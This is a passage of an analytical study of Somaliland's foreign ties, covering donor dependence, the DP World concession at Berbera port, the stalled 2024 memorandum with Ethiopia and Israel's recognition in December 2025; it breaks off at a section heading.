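Somaliland looks less financially self-reliant than it did in the 1990s. The doctoral notes argue that it is becoming a "rentier state", whose leaders rely on money from abroad instead of developing the domestic economy. According to the notes, the government pays for little more than salaries in education, health and farming, and donors pay for almost everything else.

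The government's 2025 budget supports part of this argument. It allocated 37.9 per cent to security, 6.9 per cent to education and 5.2 per cent to health. The government can afford this split because donors pay for so many health and education services, which would probably collapse if the donors left. But "rentier state" overstates the dependence of a government that funds its own payroll and controls so little of the aid. The aid also comes from many donors, none of which could bring the government down by leaving.

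No outside power guarded Somaliland's borders. Foreigners trained some of its police and coastguards, but Somaliland paid for its own army and sent it to fight alone. In 2023, Britain joined the calls for that army to withdraw from Las Anod, although it had been the largest contributor to the first phase of the Development Fund.

Diplomatic protection was even weaker. Donors that worked closely with Hargeisa continued to recognise Somalia's sovereignty. The Dutch ambassador to Kenya and Somalia said in 2017 that pressing for recognition would waste political capital on an issue nobody cared about. He also joked that Somaliland might be doing well because nobody recognised it.

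### Somalia's recovery

Somalia is now better placed to press its claim to Somaliland. On 1 December 2023, the Security Council voted unanimously to lift the arms embargo on Somalia's government, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Arms Embargo on Federal Government of Somalia* (2023). Somaliland objected the next day, according to Bloomberg News' *UN Security Council Lifts Ban on Somalia Arms Deliveries* (2023). Later that month, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank approved about $4.5 billion in debt relief, which opened the way for Somalia to borrow again.

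Somalia's government is still poor, and outside assistance provides about 60 per cent of its budget (Raxanreeb's *Somalia’s parliament approves $1.38bn national budget for 2026*). That assistance fell by 25 per cent over 2024 and 2025, according to a Somali official in Dawan Africa's *Somalia reports 25 percent drop in external aid at economic conference*. But domestic revenue rose by more than 80 per cent in three years, from a very low base (Garowe Online's *Somalia Says Declining International Aid Has Slowed the Country’s Economic Growth*). If donors cover 60 per cent of the $1.38 billion budget for 2026, the remaining $550 million or so is still about twice what Somaliland's central government plans to spend.

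Somalia has also gained stronger military partners. Turkey, which hosted three of Somalia's six rounds of talks with Somaliland, opened a large training base in Mogadishu in 2017. In January 2024 Ethiopia signed a memorandum with Somaliland, which alarmed Somalia's government. Turkey signed a defence agreement with Somalia the next month. Egypt, which is in dispute with Ethiopia over the Nile, signed a military pact with Somalia in August 2024 and began sending weapons.

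Somalia needs most of its forces to fight al-Shabaab, so an attack on Hargeisa remains unlikely. Somalia has gained more ground through politics, by admitting the North East State to the federation. An army base at Las Anod would bring Somali soldiers close to the land that Somaliland still controls.

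## The Berbera port agreement with DP World

The largest foreign investment in Somaliland came from DP World, a port operator based in Dubai. It has run Berbera's port since 2017 under a concession, a contract that lets a company operate a public facility in return for investing in it. DP World is close to the government of Dubai, one of the United Arab Emirates. According to the Century Foundation, an American research institute, a state holding company owned 80 per cent of DP World, giving Dubai's ruling family ultimate control. The deal therefore raised the possibility that Somaliland had found a patron.

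### The terms of 2016

Others had shown interest in the port before DP World. In 2011 Ethiopian and Chinese interests proposed developing it and building a railway to Ethiopia, and in 2014 Somaliland's foreign minister reportedly signed a memorandum with Bolloré, a French logistics company. According to Somaliland Current, neither plan got started, and DP World won with a larger package that included work on the road to Ethiopia and on water supply. DP World and Somaliland signed in May 2016. The port contract was part of a wider memorandum between the governments of Dubai and Somaliland, according to Maritime Professional's *DP World to Manage Somaliland Port for 30 Years* (2016).

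The parties did not publish the full agreement. The closest thing to a public primary source is the announcement that DP World (2016) made that September, which gives these terms:

- The concession lasts 30 years, with an automatic extension of 10 more.
- DP World and the government own a joint venture, in which DP World has 65 per cent control.
- The investment is "up to $442 million", in phases that depend on how much cargo the port handles.
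- The first phase consists of a 400-metre quay, a larger yard and the port's first shore cranes.
- The concession covers 4.25 square kilometres, with over 11 more available for a free zone.

The usually cited figure of $442 million was thus a ceiling, and DP World could spend less if cargo did not grow. Charter Cities Institute's *CCI Notes on the Port of Berbera Somaliland* (2022) puts the cost of the first-phase terminal at $120 million. The National (2025) puts total investment since 2017 at more than $400 million, which is hard to reconcile with one finished phase unless it covers much more than the terminal.

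The concession began on 2 March 2017, according to Gulf News' *Project worth $442 million underway to develop Port of Berbera*, so it runs until 2047, or 2057 with the extension. Somaliland's finance minister told DW in *At Port of Berbera, Dubai invests in Horn of Africa shipping* that the government earns a share of the profits, ship charges and cargo-handling fees. It also still collects customs duties. The rates it receives from the port are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it got a good price.

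DP World runs the terminal, but the Somaliland Ports Authority still governs the port and deals with the forces that guard it.

### Ethiopia's 19 per cent

Ethiopia has more than 100 million people and no coast, and the plan for Berbera depended on winning some of its trade. In March 2018 Ethiopia agreed to buy 19 per cent of the port, with 14 percentage points to come from DP World's share and 5 from Somaliland's. Ethiopia also promised to invest in the road corridor, according to Splash247's *Landlocked Ethiopia buys into DP World's Berbera facility*.

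| Shares in the port | DP World | Somaliland | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 agreement | 65% | 35% | – |
| 2018 agreement | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| After Ethiopia's share lapsed in 2022 | 65% | 35% | – |

Somaliland Current suggests that Ethiopia let DP World take the lead because a deal with Somaliland alone might have looked like recognition. With a Dubai company as an intermediary, Ethiopia could present the purchase as commercial.

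Ethiopia never acquired its share. In June 2022 Somaliland announced that Ethiopia had failed to meet the conditions for doing so, The Conversation reported. Somaliland got its 5 percentage points back but lost a partner that would have profited from sending its own cargo through Berbera.

### British money, the road and the free zone

Britain's state-owned development finance institution, British International Investment (BII), joined the project as a minority investor in early 2022, through a partnership with DP World that also covers ports in Senegal and Egypt. BII's *Africa Gateway* gives an initial commitment of about $320 million for all three ports but no separate amount for Berbera. In February 2026 BII halted new investments with DP World over alleged ties between DP World's chief executive and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A few days later, when DP World named a new chief executive,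 BII said it would resume them, according to Marine Link's *UK Development Investment Agency to Resume Joint Investments with DP World* (2026).

The port is of little use to Ethiopia without a good road. About 250 kilometres of improved road now connect Berbera to the border town of Togwajale, with a bypass around Hargeisa. The Emirates and Britain gave grants for the work, as a DP World executive describes in allAfrica's *How a Port Town in Africa Highlights the Potential of Frontier Markets*.

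DP World and the government opened the Berbera Economic Zone beside the port in March 2023. DP World modelled it on its Jebel Ali free zone in Dubai, and parliament passed special laws for it. Companies in the zone pay no tax on goods they re-export and may hire foreign workers. The government hopes these concessions will attract warehouses and factories to Berbera. It gives up some tax in return, but loses none on businesses that would otherwise have stayed away.

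### The Emirati base

Berbera has a very long runway because the Soviet Union had a military base there in the 1970s, and the United States used the site in the 1980s. In February 2017 Somaliland's parliament voted unanimously to let the United Arab Emirates establish a base there, as Medeshi Valley (2017), a Somaliland news blog, reported. The Emirates were then fighting in Yemen, just across the Gulf of Aden.

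In September 2019 President Bihi announced that the site of the planned Emirati base would become a civilian airport instead. The Emirates had begun withdrawing their troops from Yemen that summer and needed the base less. But military aircraft can still use a civilian runway, and President Irro has since offered the United States military access to Berbera.

The Emirates may also have moved military equipment through Somaliland. Bankingnews' *Νέα εστία ανάφλεξης* (5 December 2026), a Greek report on a Bloomberg investigation, described hundreds of Emirati military vehicles passing through Somaliland to Ethiopia. Bloomberg's sources said the vehicles were for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The Rift Valley Institute's *Berbera Port* had warned years earlier that closer ties with the Emirates could draw Somaliland into the Gulf states' rivalries, and such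 shipments are one way that could happen.

### What the port handles

The new terminal opened in June 2021, about a year late, and raised Berbera's annual capacity from 150,000 to 500,000 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, each equal to one standard 20-foot container). In June 2026 its capacity was still 500,000 TEU, with long-term plans for 2 million, according to allAfrica's *Somaliland's Berbera Port Emerges As East Africa Trade Gateway* (2026).

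The port works much faster than before. The table combines dockworkers' figures reported by DW with results from a BII-commissioned evaluation, as summarised in Consultancy.africa's *Investments in Somaliland's Berbera port are delivering tangible benefits* (2026).

| Measure | Before the expansion | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual container capacity | 150,000 TEU | 500,000 TEU |
| Containers handled per hour | 7 | 30 |
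| Average time a ship spends in port | 64 hours (2018) | About 25 hours (2024) |
| Share of the region's container trade | 9% (2017) | 14% (2024) |

Traffic has grown much less than capacity. In October 2025 the Dubai Media Office, the emirate's press service, reported that container volumes had risen by 30 per cent since 2017 and general cargo by 90 per cent. Even if the old port had been full in 2017, a 30 per cent increase would bring container traffic to only 195,000 TEU, or 39 per cent of the new capacity. The BII evaluation also found that the port did not yet need all its capacity.

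Berbera's reported share of regional traffic grew proportionally more than its own traffic. If both figures are right and cover the same traffic, the region's total must have shrunk by about a sixth. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea disrupted trade in 2024, so some of Berbera's gain in share may reflect its competitors' losses.

Berbera's main shortfall is in Ethiopian cargo. Planners wanted the port to handle 30 per cent of Ethiopia's trade. When researchers visited in 2022, about 95 per cent of that trade went through Djibouti and container ships came to Berbera infrequently, according to Maritime Professional. More ships come now, at least 14 container vessels a month, but there is no sign that Berbera has come close to the 30 per cent target.

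One reason is that Somaliland and Ethiopia did not sign a transit agreement when the project began. Such an agreement normally exempts sealed cargo from import duties in the country it crosses. Without it, an Ethiopian importer cannot be sure what a shipment will cost or how long it will spend at the border. The two governments still had no transit agreement in November 2025, according to NTU's *DP World launches shipping corridor between Dubai and Somaliland* (2025). Djibouti already has the customs arrangements, a railway to Addis Ababa and a main container terminal with about three times Berbera's capacity.

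Berbera has a better chance in eastern Ethiopia, which is far from the Djibouti railway. The BII evaluation's modelling found that Berbera could compete on cost in parts of that region. The evaluation estimated that the improved port saved all importers and exporters using it a combined $8.4 million in transport costs in 2024.

The same evaluation found that the port and the economic zone supported about 2,490 jobs in 2024 and added $45.1 million to the economy. It attributed 921 of those jobs and $16.7 million, roughly 0.4 per cent of Somaliland's economic output, to the expansion itself. BII had an interest in a favourable result, but these estimates are modest and leave out any benefit to shoppers from cheaper imports. DP World points to the revenue of Berbera's local government, which rose from $1.5 million in 2012 to $14 million in 2024. Some of that growth must have come before the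 concession began in 2017.

### Secrecy, dockworkers and clan shares

Many Somalilanders were suspicious of the deal from the start. According to the University of Birmingham's *Berbera Port*, the government did not explain why it had chosen DP World or publish the terms. Parliament approved the agreement in a joint sitting of its two houses that Somaliland Current calls highly polarised. Some people thought $442 million was too little for the country's most valuable asset. Because the terms were secret, the public could not settle this complaint by comparing the government's share with what other ports receive.

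The dockworkers had a more immediate grievance. Men known as the *Geelle*, or "camels", have carried cargo on their backs at Berbera since at least the nineteenth century, and membership of their association passes down through families. African Arguments' *The making of a global port, and the unmaking of a people* reports that they handled only 30 per cent of the port's goods after the new cranes began operating in 2021. Their union had more than 1,000 members. DP World declined to hire them but hired 500 other labourers, who arrange cargo inside the ships, with regular pay and medical insurance. The *Geelle* protested several times, though some welcomed the cranes and hoped that their children would get office jobs at the port.

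People who did get jobs at the port have done well. *Berbera's Economic Boom* (Saxafi Media, 2026) reports the findings of researchers from DIIS and other institutions, who interviewed 20 people in Hargeisa and Berbera in July 2026. Monthly wages at the port had reportedly risen from about $100 to at least $700. Workers now receive their pay through banks, which gives them a financial record and makes it easier to borrow. The researchers also found that education, family connections and existing wealth affected who could benefit. Those who benefited included established importers, property developers, transport firms and some hereditary dockworkers. This can be consistent with the earlier account, since a few secure jobs can make some dockworkers' families richer while most of the manual work disappears.

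Jobs and rising land prices in Berbera help the Habar Awal more than most other clans, and do little for the Dhulbahante or the Gadabursi, because of who lives in the town. A researcher's estimate in robertk.space's *Donor influence in Berbera in 2019* puts the Habar Awal, mostly Esa Musa, at about 65 per cent of the town's 75,000 people, the Habar Yunis at 15 per cent and the Habar Je'lo at 10 per cent. Nobody has published a count of the port's jobs or contracts by clan, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

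At the same time, the Esa Musa have lost influence over the port itself, which they fought the government for in 1992. *The revival and re-embedding of Somali ports* argues that the concession cut the port's old ties to the town and gave both DP World and the central government more control over its management and revenue. A Habar Awal family might gain from the value of its land while its elders lose their say over who works on the docks. The Rift Valley Institute feared that changes like this could upset the political settlement of the 1990s, and recommended also creating jobs in Somaliland's poorest regions. So far, quarrels over the port have led to protests but not to fighting between clans.

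### Contracting with an unrecognised government

DP World did not need any state to recognise Somaliland before signing, because a contract depends on whether each party can perform its side and has reason to keep doing so. Somaliland's government controlled Berbera, so it could provide the land, permits and police protection. DP World could provide cranes and ships. Each would lose a great deal if the other withdrew. Spending in phases limited how much DP World had at risk at any time.

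Companies usually want legal protection too, so a large concession normally names the law that governs it, often a third country's, and sends disputes to private arbitrators abroad. The published accounts of the Berbera agreement do not identify its governing law or place of arbitration. An arbitration clause can bind an unrecognised government that has agreed to it, but Somaliland cannot join the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, which serves member states. Somaliland also has few assets abroad that a company could seize after winning a case.

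Legal remedies protect investors less than they seem to, even in a recognised state. Djibouti seized DP World's container terminal at Doraleh in 2018 and refused to return it after arbitrators in London ruled for the company. DP World has weaker legal remedies at Berbera, but Somaliland has more reason than Djibouti to keep the company because few others of its size would invest there.

### Somalia's attempts to cancel the deal

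Somalia's government regards Berbera as its own port and the agreement as illegal. In March 2018, after Ethiopia joined the project, the government declared the agreement void and banned DP World from Somalia, but work at the port continued. In April, Hiiraan Online reported a Somaliland minister's reply that Somalia could not interfere.

Somalia's cabinet tried again to end the Berbera agreement on 12 January 2026, less than three weeks after Israel recognised Somaliland. It cancelled all agreements with the Emirates, including security cooperation and arrangements at the ports of Berbera, Bosaso and Kismayo. Maritime Professional's *Somalia Ends Port Deals, Security Cooperation with UAE* (2026) quotes the cabinet's accusation that the Emirates had taken "hostile actions undermining national sovereignty". According to India Seatrade News (2026), Somaliland and Puntland rejected the decision,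 and DP World said it was still operating at Berbera under its existing agreements.

Somalia could end its own security agreements with the Emirates, but it was not a party to the Berbera concession and has no police or customs officers at the port to stop ships from unloading. It could therefore close Berbera only if shipping lines, insurers or DP World's investors treated the contract as void, which they have not done. British International Investment invested in the port four years after Somalia's first ban, although Britain recognises Somalia's sovereignty over Somaliland.

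The dispute could still raise costs. A company considering Berbera has to allow for the possibility that Somalia will one day control it, or that a foreign court will accept Somalia's view of the contract. Few large investors have followed DP World so far, though legal risk is only one possible reason.

Relations between Somalia and the Emirates worsened late in the year. In October President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud still said he wanted to repair them, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Open to Restoring Relations With UAE, President Says* (2026). In a televised speech on 17 November, he attacked the Emirates over their ports and military facilities. Two days later, his government gave the Emirati ambassador 72 hours to leave and recalled its own envoy, as allAfrica's *Somalia-UAE Rupture* (2026) reported.

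The expulsion may have changed little in practice. Garowe Online's *Somalia's President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud Escalates UAE Tensions* (2026) carried an official statement that the Emirates had already closed their embassy and withdrawn their diplomats in January. But the October report described both countries' embassies as open.

### The Emirates as a possible patron

A patron pays much of a de facto state's budget, guards its borders or protects it diplomatically. The Emirates do not pay Somaliland's budget. Their road grant and DP World's investment helped build infrastructure, and the port brings the government some income, but the government still pays its staff mainly from customs duties. Those duties give DP World potential leverage, because Berbera is Somaliland's only international port and the government would quickly run short of money if the company stopped work there. The government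 depends on DP World as a contractor, not as a source of subsidy, and the company would also lose income if it stopped work.

The Emirates do not guard Somaliland's borders either. Their planned base became an airport, and Emirati forces did not help Somaliland's army when it lost Las Anod in 2023. A security consultant told The National that Berbera lacks the regional security guarantees that Djibouti has.

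The diplomatic evidence is less clear. Mohamud accused the Emirates of playing "a significant role" in Israel's decision to recognise Somaliland and of refusing to join other Arab and Muslim countries in condemning it. Saxafi Media (2026), in *Hassan Sheikh Accuses UAE of Undermining Somalia's Unity, Targets Somaliland Ties*, notes that nobody has independently established that the Emirates played such a role. If they did refuse to condemn the decision, they gave Somaliland some diplomatic support when it had very little. But they have not recognised Somaliland themselves, and they held an elected seat on the UN Security Council in 2023, when the Council called on Somaliland to withdraw its forces from Las Anod.

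By these tests the Emirates are a powerful investor with their own military interests, not a patron as Turkey is to Northern Cyprus. They could become one if they took on Somaliland's payroll or its defence, but for now they have most of what they want from Berbera without paying for either.

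## The 2024 memorandum with Ethiopia and why it stalled

Ethiopia wanted a naval base, which DP World's port contract could not provide. It had lost its coast when Eritrea became independent in 1993. On 1 January 2024 its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, signed a memorandum of understanding with President Bihi in Addis Ababa. Bihi announced that Ethiopia would recognise Somaliland in return for a lease on part of its coast. By December 2026 Ethiopia had not recognised Somaliland and had no base there.

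### What the two governments announced

Neither government has published the memorandum's text, but each gave its own account within three days. Somaliland's account is in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Republic of Somaliland Government signs Memorandum of Understanding (MoU)* (2024). Ethiopia's is a government statement that the broadcaster Fana carried in *No party or country will be affected by MoU* (2024).

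| | Somaliland, 1 January | Ethiopia, 3 January |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 20 km of "sea access" for Ethiopia's navy | A naval base and commercial shipping services |
| Term | 50-year lease | A lease, with no length given |
| Payment | None mentioned | A share in Ethiopian Airlines equivalent to the lease |
| Recognition | Ethiopia "will formally recognize" Somaliland | An "in-depth assessment" before Ethiopia takes a position |

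In Ethiopia's version, Somaliland gets shares in Ethiopia's state airline in return for the lease, and Ethiopia also agrees to assess whether to recognize Somaliland. Ethiopia could therefore take the base, hand over the shares, study recognition for years and still say it had kept its word. In Somaliland's version, Ethiopia agrees to recognize Somaliland in return for the lease.

Other details are less certain. The De Facto States Research Unit, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, understood that the base would occupy 20 km of land around Lughaya, west of Berbera, and that Ethiopia would use Berbera itself for trade. It thought Somaliland's stake might be in Ethio Telecom, the state telephone company, instead of the airline. *Ethiopia Seeking to Regain Access to the Sea* (Czerep 2024) described a new commercial port beside the base, in Awdal near the border with Djibouti, and a 90-km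 railway. The difference matters to Somaliland because a second port would compete with Berbera for the Ethiopian cargo that Berbera was built to attract.

The two governments were supposed to settle the details by the end of January. In February Somaliland said it had appointed a technical team, international lawyers and a high-level advisory group to carry out the agreement, Addis Standard reported. In May, however, unnamed diplomats told Hiiraan Online that Ethiopia had taken no steps to implement the deal and denied ever promising recognition (*Ethiopia denies promising recognition to Somaliland*, 2024). In June Abiy's office dismissed as "fake content" reports that it had revoked the memorandum, according to allAfrica.

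These statements are compatible if the memorandum promised only an assessment, which it probably did. If Somaliland had an unconditional promise in writing, it would have had a strong reason to publish the text once Ethiopia began denying such a promise.

### Opposition in Somalia and Somaliland

Somalia's cabinet held an emergency meeting on 2 January, declared the memorandum "null and void" and recalled its ambassador from Ethiopia, according to Addis Standard. President Mohamud then signed a law nullifying it (JURIST, 2024). In February, Somalia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) argued that Somaliland is a regional administration and that Somalia's constitution bars regional administrations from making agreements with other countries.

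Somalia had also declared Ethiopia's planned 19 per cent share of Berbera's port void, but could not stop work there. Ethiopia's statement compared the lease to that share, which it wrongly said had brought "no murmur or complaint". Somalia had more influence this time because Ethiopia wanted to keep its soldiers in Somalia, where they were fighting al-Shabaab. During 2024 Somalia threatened to send them home unless Ethiopia dropped the deal, and signed its defence agreements with Turkey and Egypt.

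The memorandum also met opposition inside Somaliland. The defence minister, Abdiqani Mohamud Ateye, who came from Awdal, resigned in protest within days, and people demonstrated in the region. Geeska's *Ethiopia, Red Sea and the Somali Republic(s)* (2024) describes how the memorandum revived old Somali fears of Ethiopia. Many people in Awdal already felt that the Isaaq dominated the state, and now the government in Hargeisa was offering part of their coast to a foreign navy.

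### The Ankara Declaration

Turkey, which had close ties to Somalia and good relations with Ethiopia, mediated between them. On 11 December 2024, Mohamud and Abiy agreed on a joint declaration in Ankara. Irro succeeded Bihi as president of Somaliland the next day.

In the *Ankara Declaration* (Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), the leaders of Ethiopia and Somalia reaffirmed their respect for each other's territorial integrity and agreed to negotiate commercial arrangements, including leases, that would give Ethiopia "reliable, secure and sustainable access" to the sea "under the sovereign authority" of Somalia. Talks were to begin by the end of February 2025 and produce a signed agreement within four months.

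The declaration mentions neither Somaliland nor the memorandum. Mohamud could treat its words about territorial integrity as the end of Ethiopia's deal with Hargeisa, and Abiy did not have to renounce the deal in public. The Institute for the Study of War's *Africa File Special Edition* says that Somalia had insisted in earlier talks that Ethiopia withdraw from the deal, and it interprets the declaration as implicitly accepting Somalia's position.

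The first round of talks took place in Ankara on 18 February 2025, according to the Turkish foreign ministry's *Statement on the First Round of Technical Negotiations between Somalia and Ethiopia* (2025). An agreement was due by the middle of that year but had still not appeared in the autumn of 2026. In October, according to Kulane's *Somali Cumhurbaşkanı Mahmud* (2026), Mohamud said that Ethiopia could use two or three Somali ports for its imports and exports but had not formally applied to do so.

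Relations between the two governments still improved. allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Est* (2026) reported that Mohamud and Abiy met four times in the first half of the year, and Garowe Online's *Hassan Sheikh and Abiy Meet as Somalia-Ethiopia Relations Face Regional Challenges* (2026) reported that they met again in Turkey in November.

### The memorandum in late 2026

Neither side has formally cancelled the memorandum. In Garowe Online's *Somalia Says Ankara Declaration Governs Ties With Ethiopia* (2026), a Somali minister of state, Ali Mohamed Omar, said it was not worth spending much time on whether the deal was suspended, abandoned or still active.

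Somaliland's government still wants an agreement. In October 2026 its foreign ministry said that Somalia's campaign against the memorandum contradicted Mohamud's professed support for Ethiopian access to the sea (allAfrica, *Ethiopia*, 2026). The charge is weak, because Mohamud was offering commercial access through an agreement with Mogadishu, while the memorandum offered a naval base through an agreement with Hargeisa.

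A week later, Somaliland's foreign minister, Abdirahman Dahir Adan Bakal, said his government was ready to discuss Ethiopia's use of the coast and of Berbera. When asked about the memorandum, he gave no terms or timetable (allAfrica). That week, President Irro declared his support for Ethiopia's security after diplomatic and military contacts between the two governments (allAfrica). Somaliland sent representatives to a maritime security workshop that the Ethiopian navy held in Addis Ababa at the end of the month (allAfrica).

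Ethiopia's ambassador to Israel, Tesfaye Yetaye Anteneh, explained in October why his country had not gone further. If Ethiopia recognised Somaliland, he said, Somalia would ask Ethiopian troops to leave, and al-Shabaab could take advantage of their absence to attack Somalia, Somaliland and perhaps Ethiopia. Somaliland's ambassador to Israel, Mohamed Hagi, had argued a few days earlier that recognition would bring Ethiopia "zero security threat" and that Somalia's ties with Ethiopia's rivals were the greater danger. allAfrica published both arguments.

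Anteneh's fear is reasonable, given what Somalia threatened in 2024, but expelling the Ethiopians would also hurt Somalia, which needs help against al-Shabaab. Barnett (2026) notes in *Analyzing the Ethiopian-Somaliland Deal, Two Years On* that the al-Shabaab attacks he warned of after the signing have not happened, although the group still has networks across the region. This is weak evidence about the effects of recognition, because Ethiopia never recognised Somaliland.

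### Ethiopia's other routes to the sea

Ethiopia's search for a coast has increasingly turned towards Eritrea, whose port of Assab lies close to the Ethiopian border. Fighting broke out again near that border in November 2026. Ethiopian forces had driven fighters from Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region, back to the border, and artillery fire was reported near the disputed town of Badme, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Fighting Reignites, Raising Fears of Wider War* (2026). On 26 November Abiy told parliament that Ethiopia would not invade Eritrea to reach the Red Sea. Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026) reports that he also accused Eritrea of arming Ethiopia's enemies and warned of consequences if it continued.

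Eritrea replied that landlocked countries may negotiate commercial access but have no right to ports or naval deployments. allAfrica's *Eritrea Accuses Ethiopia of Using Maritime Diplomacy to 'Camouflage Its Irredentist Ambitions'* (2026) recounts that Eritrea also complained about remarks by Ethiopia's army chief, Birhanu Jula, who had reportedly made claims concerning Zeila, which is on the coast that Somaliland governs. If the report is accurate, Somalilanders who distrusted the lease have another reason to worry about a much larger neighbour with a base on their shore.

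Somalia joined Egypt, Eritrea and Sudan at a summit on 4 October that called for coastal states to keep responsibility for Red Sea matters, and Ethiopia's state news agency attacked Mohamud for attending (allAfrica). Somalia's attendance supports Hagi's argument that Ethiopia gets little loyalty from Somalia in return for its restraint. It also shows the risk to Ethiopia of recognising Somaliland, because Somalia could respond by moving even closer to Egypt and Eritrea during a conflict on Ethiopia's northern border.

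War in Yemen has given Ethiopia another reason to want a second route. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have advanced towards the Bab-el-Mandeb strait, which connects the Red Sea to the Gulf of Aden. A commentary in allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) argues that this makes Berbera more valuable. Ships from Asia can reach Berbera or Djibouti without passing through the strait, but they would have to pass through it to reach Assab. Djibouti is much closer to the danger than Berbera is. Ethiopian importers could use Berbera more without any change in Somaliland's status, so this is a better argument for a transit agreement than for recognition.

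### Who would go first

The memorandum proposed to exchange recognition, a single act that governments rarely take back, for a fifty-year lease of land. If Ethiopia recognised Somaliland first, it would face the full diplomatic backlash at once and then depend on several future governments in Hargeisa to honour the lease. If Somaliland handed over the coast first, Ethiopia would have its base and little reason to finish its assessment of recognition. Somaliland would also have no realistic way to remove a much stronger army.

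No court could have settled a dispute between Somaliland and Ethiopia. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and Somaliland's statehood was part of the negotiation. Many memorandums of understanding are also not legally binding. Somaliland's officials therefore insisted on recognition as a condition of the lease, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

DP World had limited its risk at Berbera by spending in phases, but recognition is harder to grant in stages. Ethiopia had already taken most of the smaller steps by keeping an office in Hargeisa and accepting Somaliland's passports.

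The two governments could still have signed a binding lease and an act of recognition on the same day. Ethiopia would then have had to trust Somaliland to honor the lease, but Ethiopian soldiers already on the site would have protected its interest fairly well. Distrust was therefore probably not the main obstacle. The reason Anteneh gave for holding back was Somalia's likely response, not fear that Somaliland would cheat.

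### Somalia's cheaper offer

Somalia already had international recognition, so it could offer Ethiopia access to the sea without asking for recognition in return. An agreement with Mogadishu would not offend the African Union or endanger Ethiopia's troops in Somalia. Somaliland could not make the same offer, because recognition was what it wanted most.

Somalia's offer was also worth less. The Ankara Declaration refers to commercial arrangements, and Mohamud's offer in 2026 covered imports and exports, not warships. Somalia's government does not control Berbera or the coast around Lughaya, so it cannot provide the places Ethiopia had discussed with Bihi. If Mohamud is right that Ethiopia never applied to use Somali ports, Ethiopia did not value them very highly. The offer may have been more useful to Abiy as a way out of the quarrel, because he could put the memorandum aside and still say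 he was pursuing access to the sea.

A parent state can make this kind of counter-offer whenever a de facto state tries to trade something for recognition. The counter-offer can be worth less than the original, as long as the difference is too small to justify the consequences of recognising the de facto state.

### The cost of announcing it early

Bihi announced that Ethiopia would recognize Somaliland before it had done so and while the details were still unsettled. Somalia's cabinet met the next day, and over the following eleven months Somalia found allies, pressed foreign governments to object and negotiated an alternative. If Somaliland and Ethiopia had negotiated in secret until Ethiopia granted recognition, Somalia would have been protesting after the fact.

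Publicity could still have helped Somaliland, since a government may keep a promise that no court can enforce to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it in public. But Ethiopia's own statement had promised only an assessment, so it could delay indefinitely without contradicting itself. Bihi may also have wanted credit at home before that November's election, which he lost.

### Whether the deal raised Somaliland's price

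Somaliland may have gained something from the deal even though it failed. Ethiopia, the host of the African Union, had said publicly that it would consider recognition, and this made the idea look less eccentric. Other governments with an interest in the Gulf of Aden also learned from the announcement that Somaliland would trade military access for recognition, and that they might have competitors. Any government that wanted a base there now had a reason to make a serious offer before Ethiopia returned with one.

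There is little evidence for this. Israel recognised Somaliland less than two years after the memorandum, but the timing does not show that the memorandum influenced its decision. Somaliland also does not seem to have demanded more from Ethiopia. In October 2026 Bakal was still offering the coast and the port, and he did not publicly name recognition as a condition, although he may have been saving his terms for private talks.

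The attempt also harmed Somaliland. The dispute gave Somalia a reason to seek military help from Turkey and Egypt. The plan for Lughaya angered people in Awdal, where another quarrel would be most damaging to Hargeisa after it had lost Las Anod.

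## Israel's recognition in 2025 and the attempt to win Washington's

Ethiopia had announced that it would study recognition, which gave Somalia eleven months to find allies and offer an alternative. Israel gave no such warning before its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced on 26 December 2025 that it had recognised Somaliland. *ANTICIPATION DEFICIT* (Idaan, 2026), an openly partisan essay, argues that Somalia's government was as unprepared for this as it had been for the Ethiopian memorandum. Somalia also had little to bargain with against Israel. It could threaten to send Ethiopia's soldiers home, but it has never had diplomatic relations with Israel to break off.

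### The joint declaration and the embassies

Netanyahu, his foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar and President Irro signed a joint declaration in which Israel and Somaliland recognised each other. They did so over a video call, according to *Selective Diplomacy*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Netanyahu said the declaration was in the spirit of the Abraham Accords, the agreements under which the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and other Arab states established relations with Israel from 2020. Irro said that Somaliland would join the accords.

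Majumdar reports that Netanyahu promised immediate cooperation in agriculture, health, technology and the economy. Irro hoped for broader cooperation, and allAfrica reports that he also mentioned infrastructure, trade, investment and security when he received Israel's ambassador in November 2026.

Israel's interest is mainly military. Somaliland's coast faces Yemen, from which the Iran-allied Houthis have fired on Israel and on ships in the Red Sea. RUSI reports that former Israeli officials explained the decision to recognize Somaliland as a way to cooperate on maritime security, gain a base from which to watch the Houthis, and further a wider effort to surround Iran's allies. Reports of a possible Israeli base have persisted despite denials.

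The two governments then took the usual steps between states:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Israel and Somaliland sign the joint declaration |
| 6 January 2026 | Sa'ar visits Hargeisa |
| February 2026 | Somaliland names Mohamed Hagi as ambassador to Israel |
| April 2026 | Israel names Michael Lotem as ambassador to Somaliland |
| 15 June 2026 | Somaliland opens an embassy in Jerusalem during Irro's visit |
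| 1 November 2026 | Lotem presents his credentials in Hargeisa |

Irro's trip in June was his first state visit anywhere, according to New Vision's *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026). Most countries keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv because the status of Jerusalem is disputed. Somaliland made a concession to Israel that few governments will make by putting its embassy in Jerusalem, but this also made Arab governments harder to win over.

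Lotem is the first ambassador any sovereign state has accredited to Somaliland, according to Israel National News' *Historic first* (2026). i24NEWS's *Israeli ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland as embassy plans advance* (2026) reports that officials laid the cornerstone of an Israeli embassy after the ceremony. Lotem will not live in Hargeisa for now, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Ambassador to Somaliland Michael Lotem presents credentials*.

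### Responses abroad

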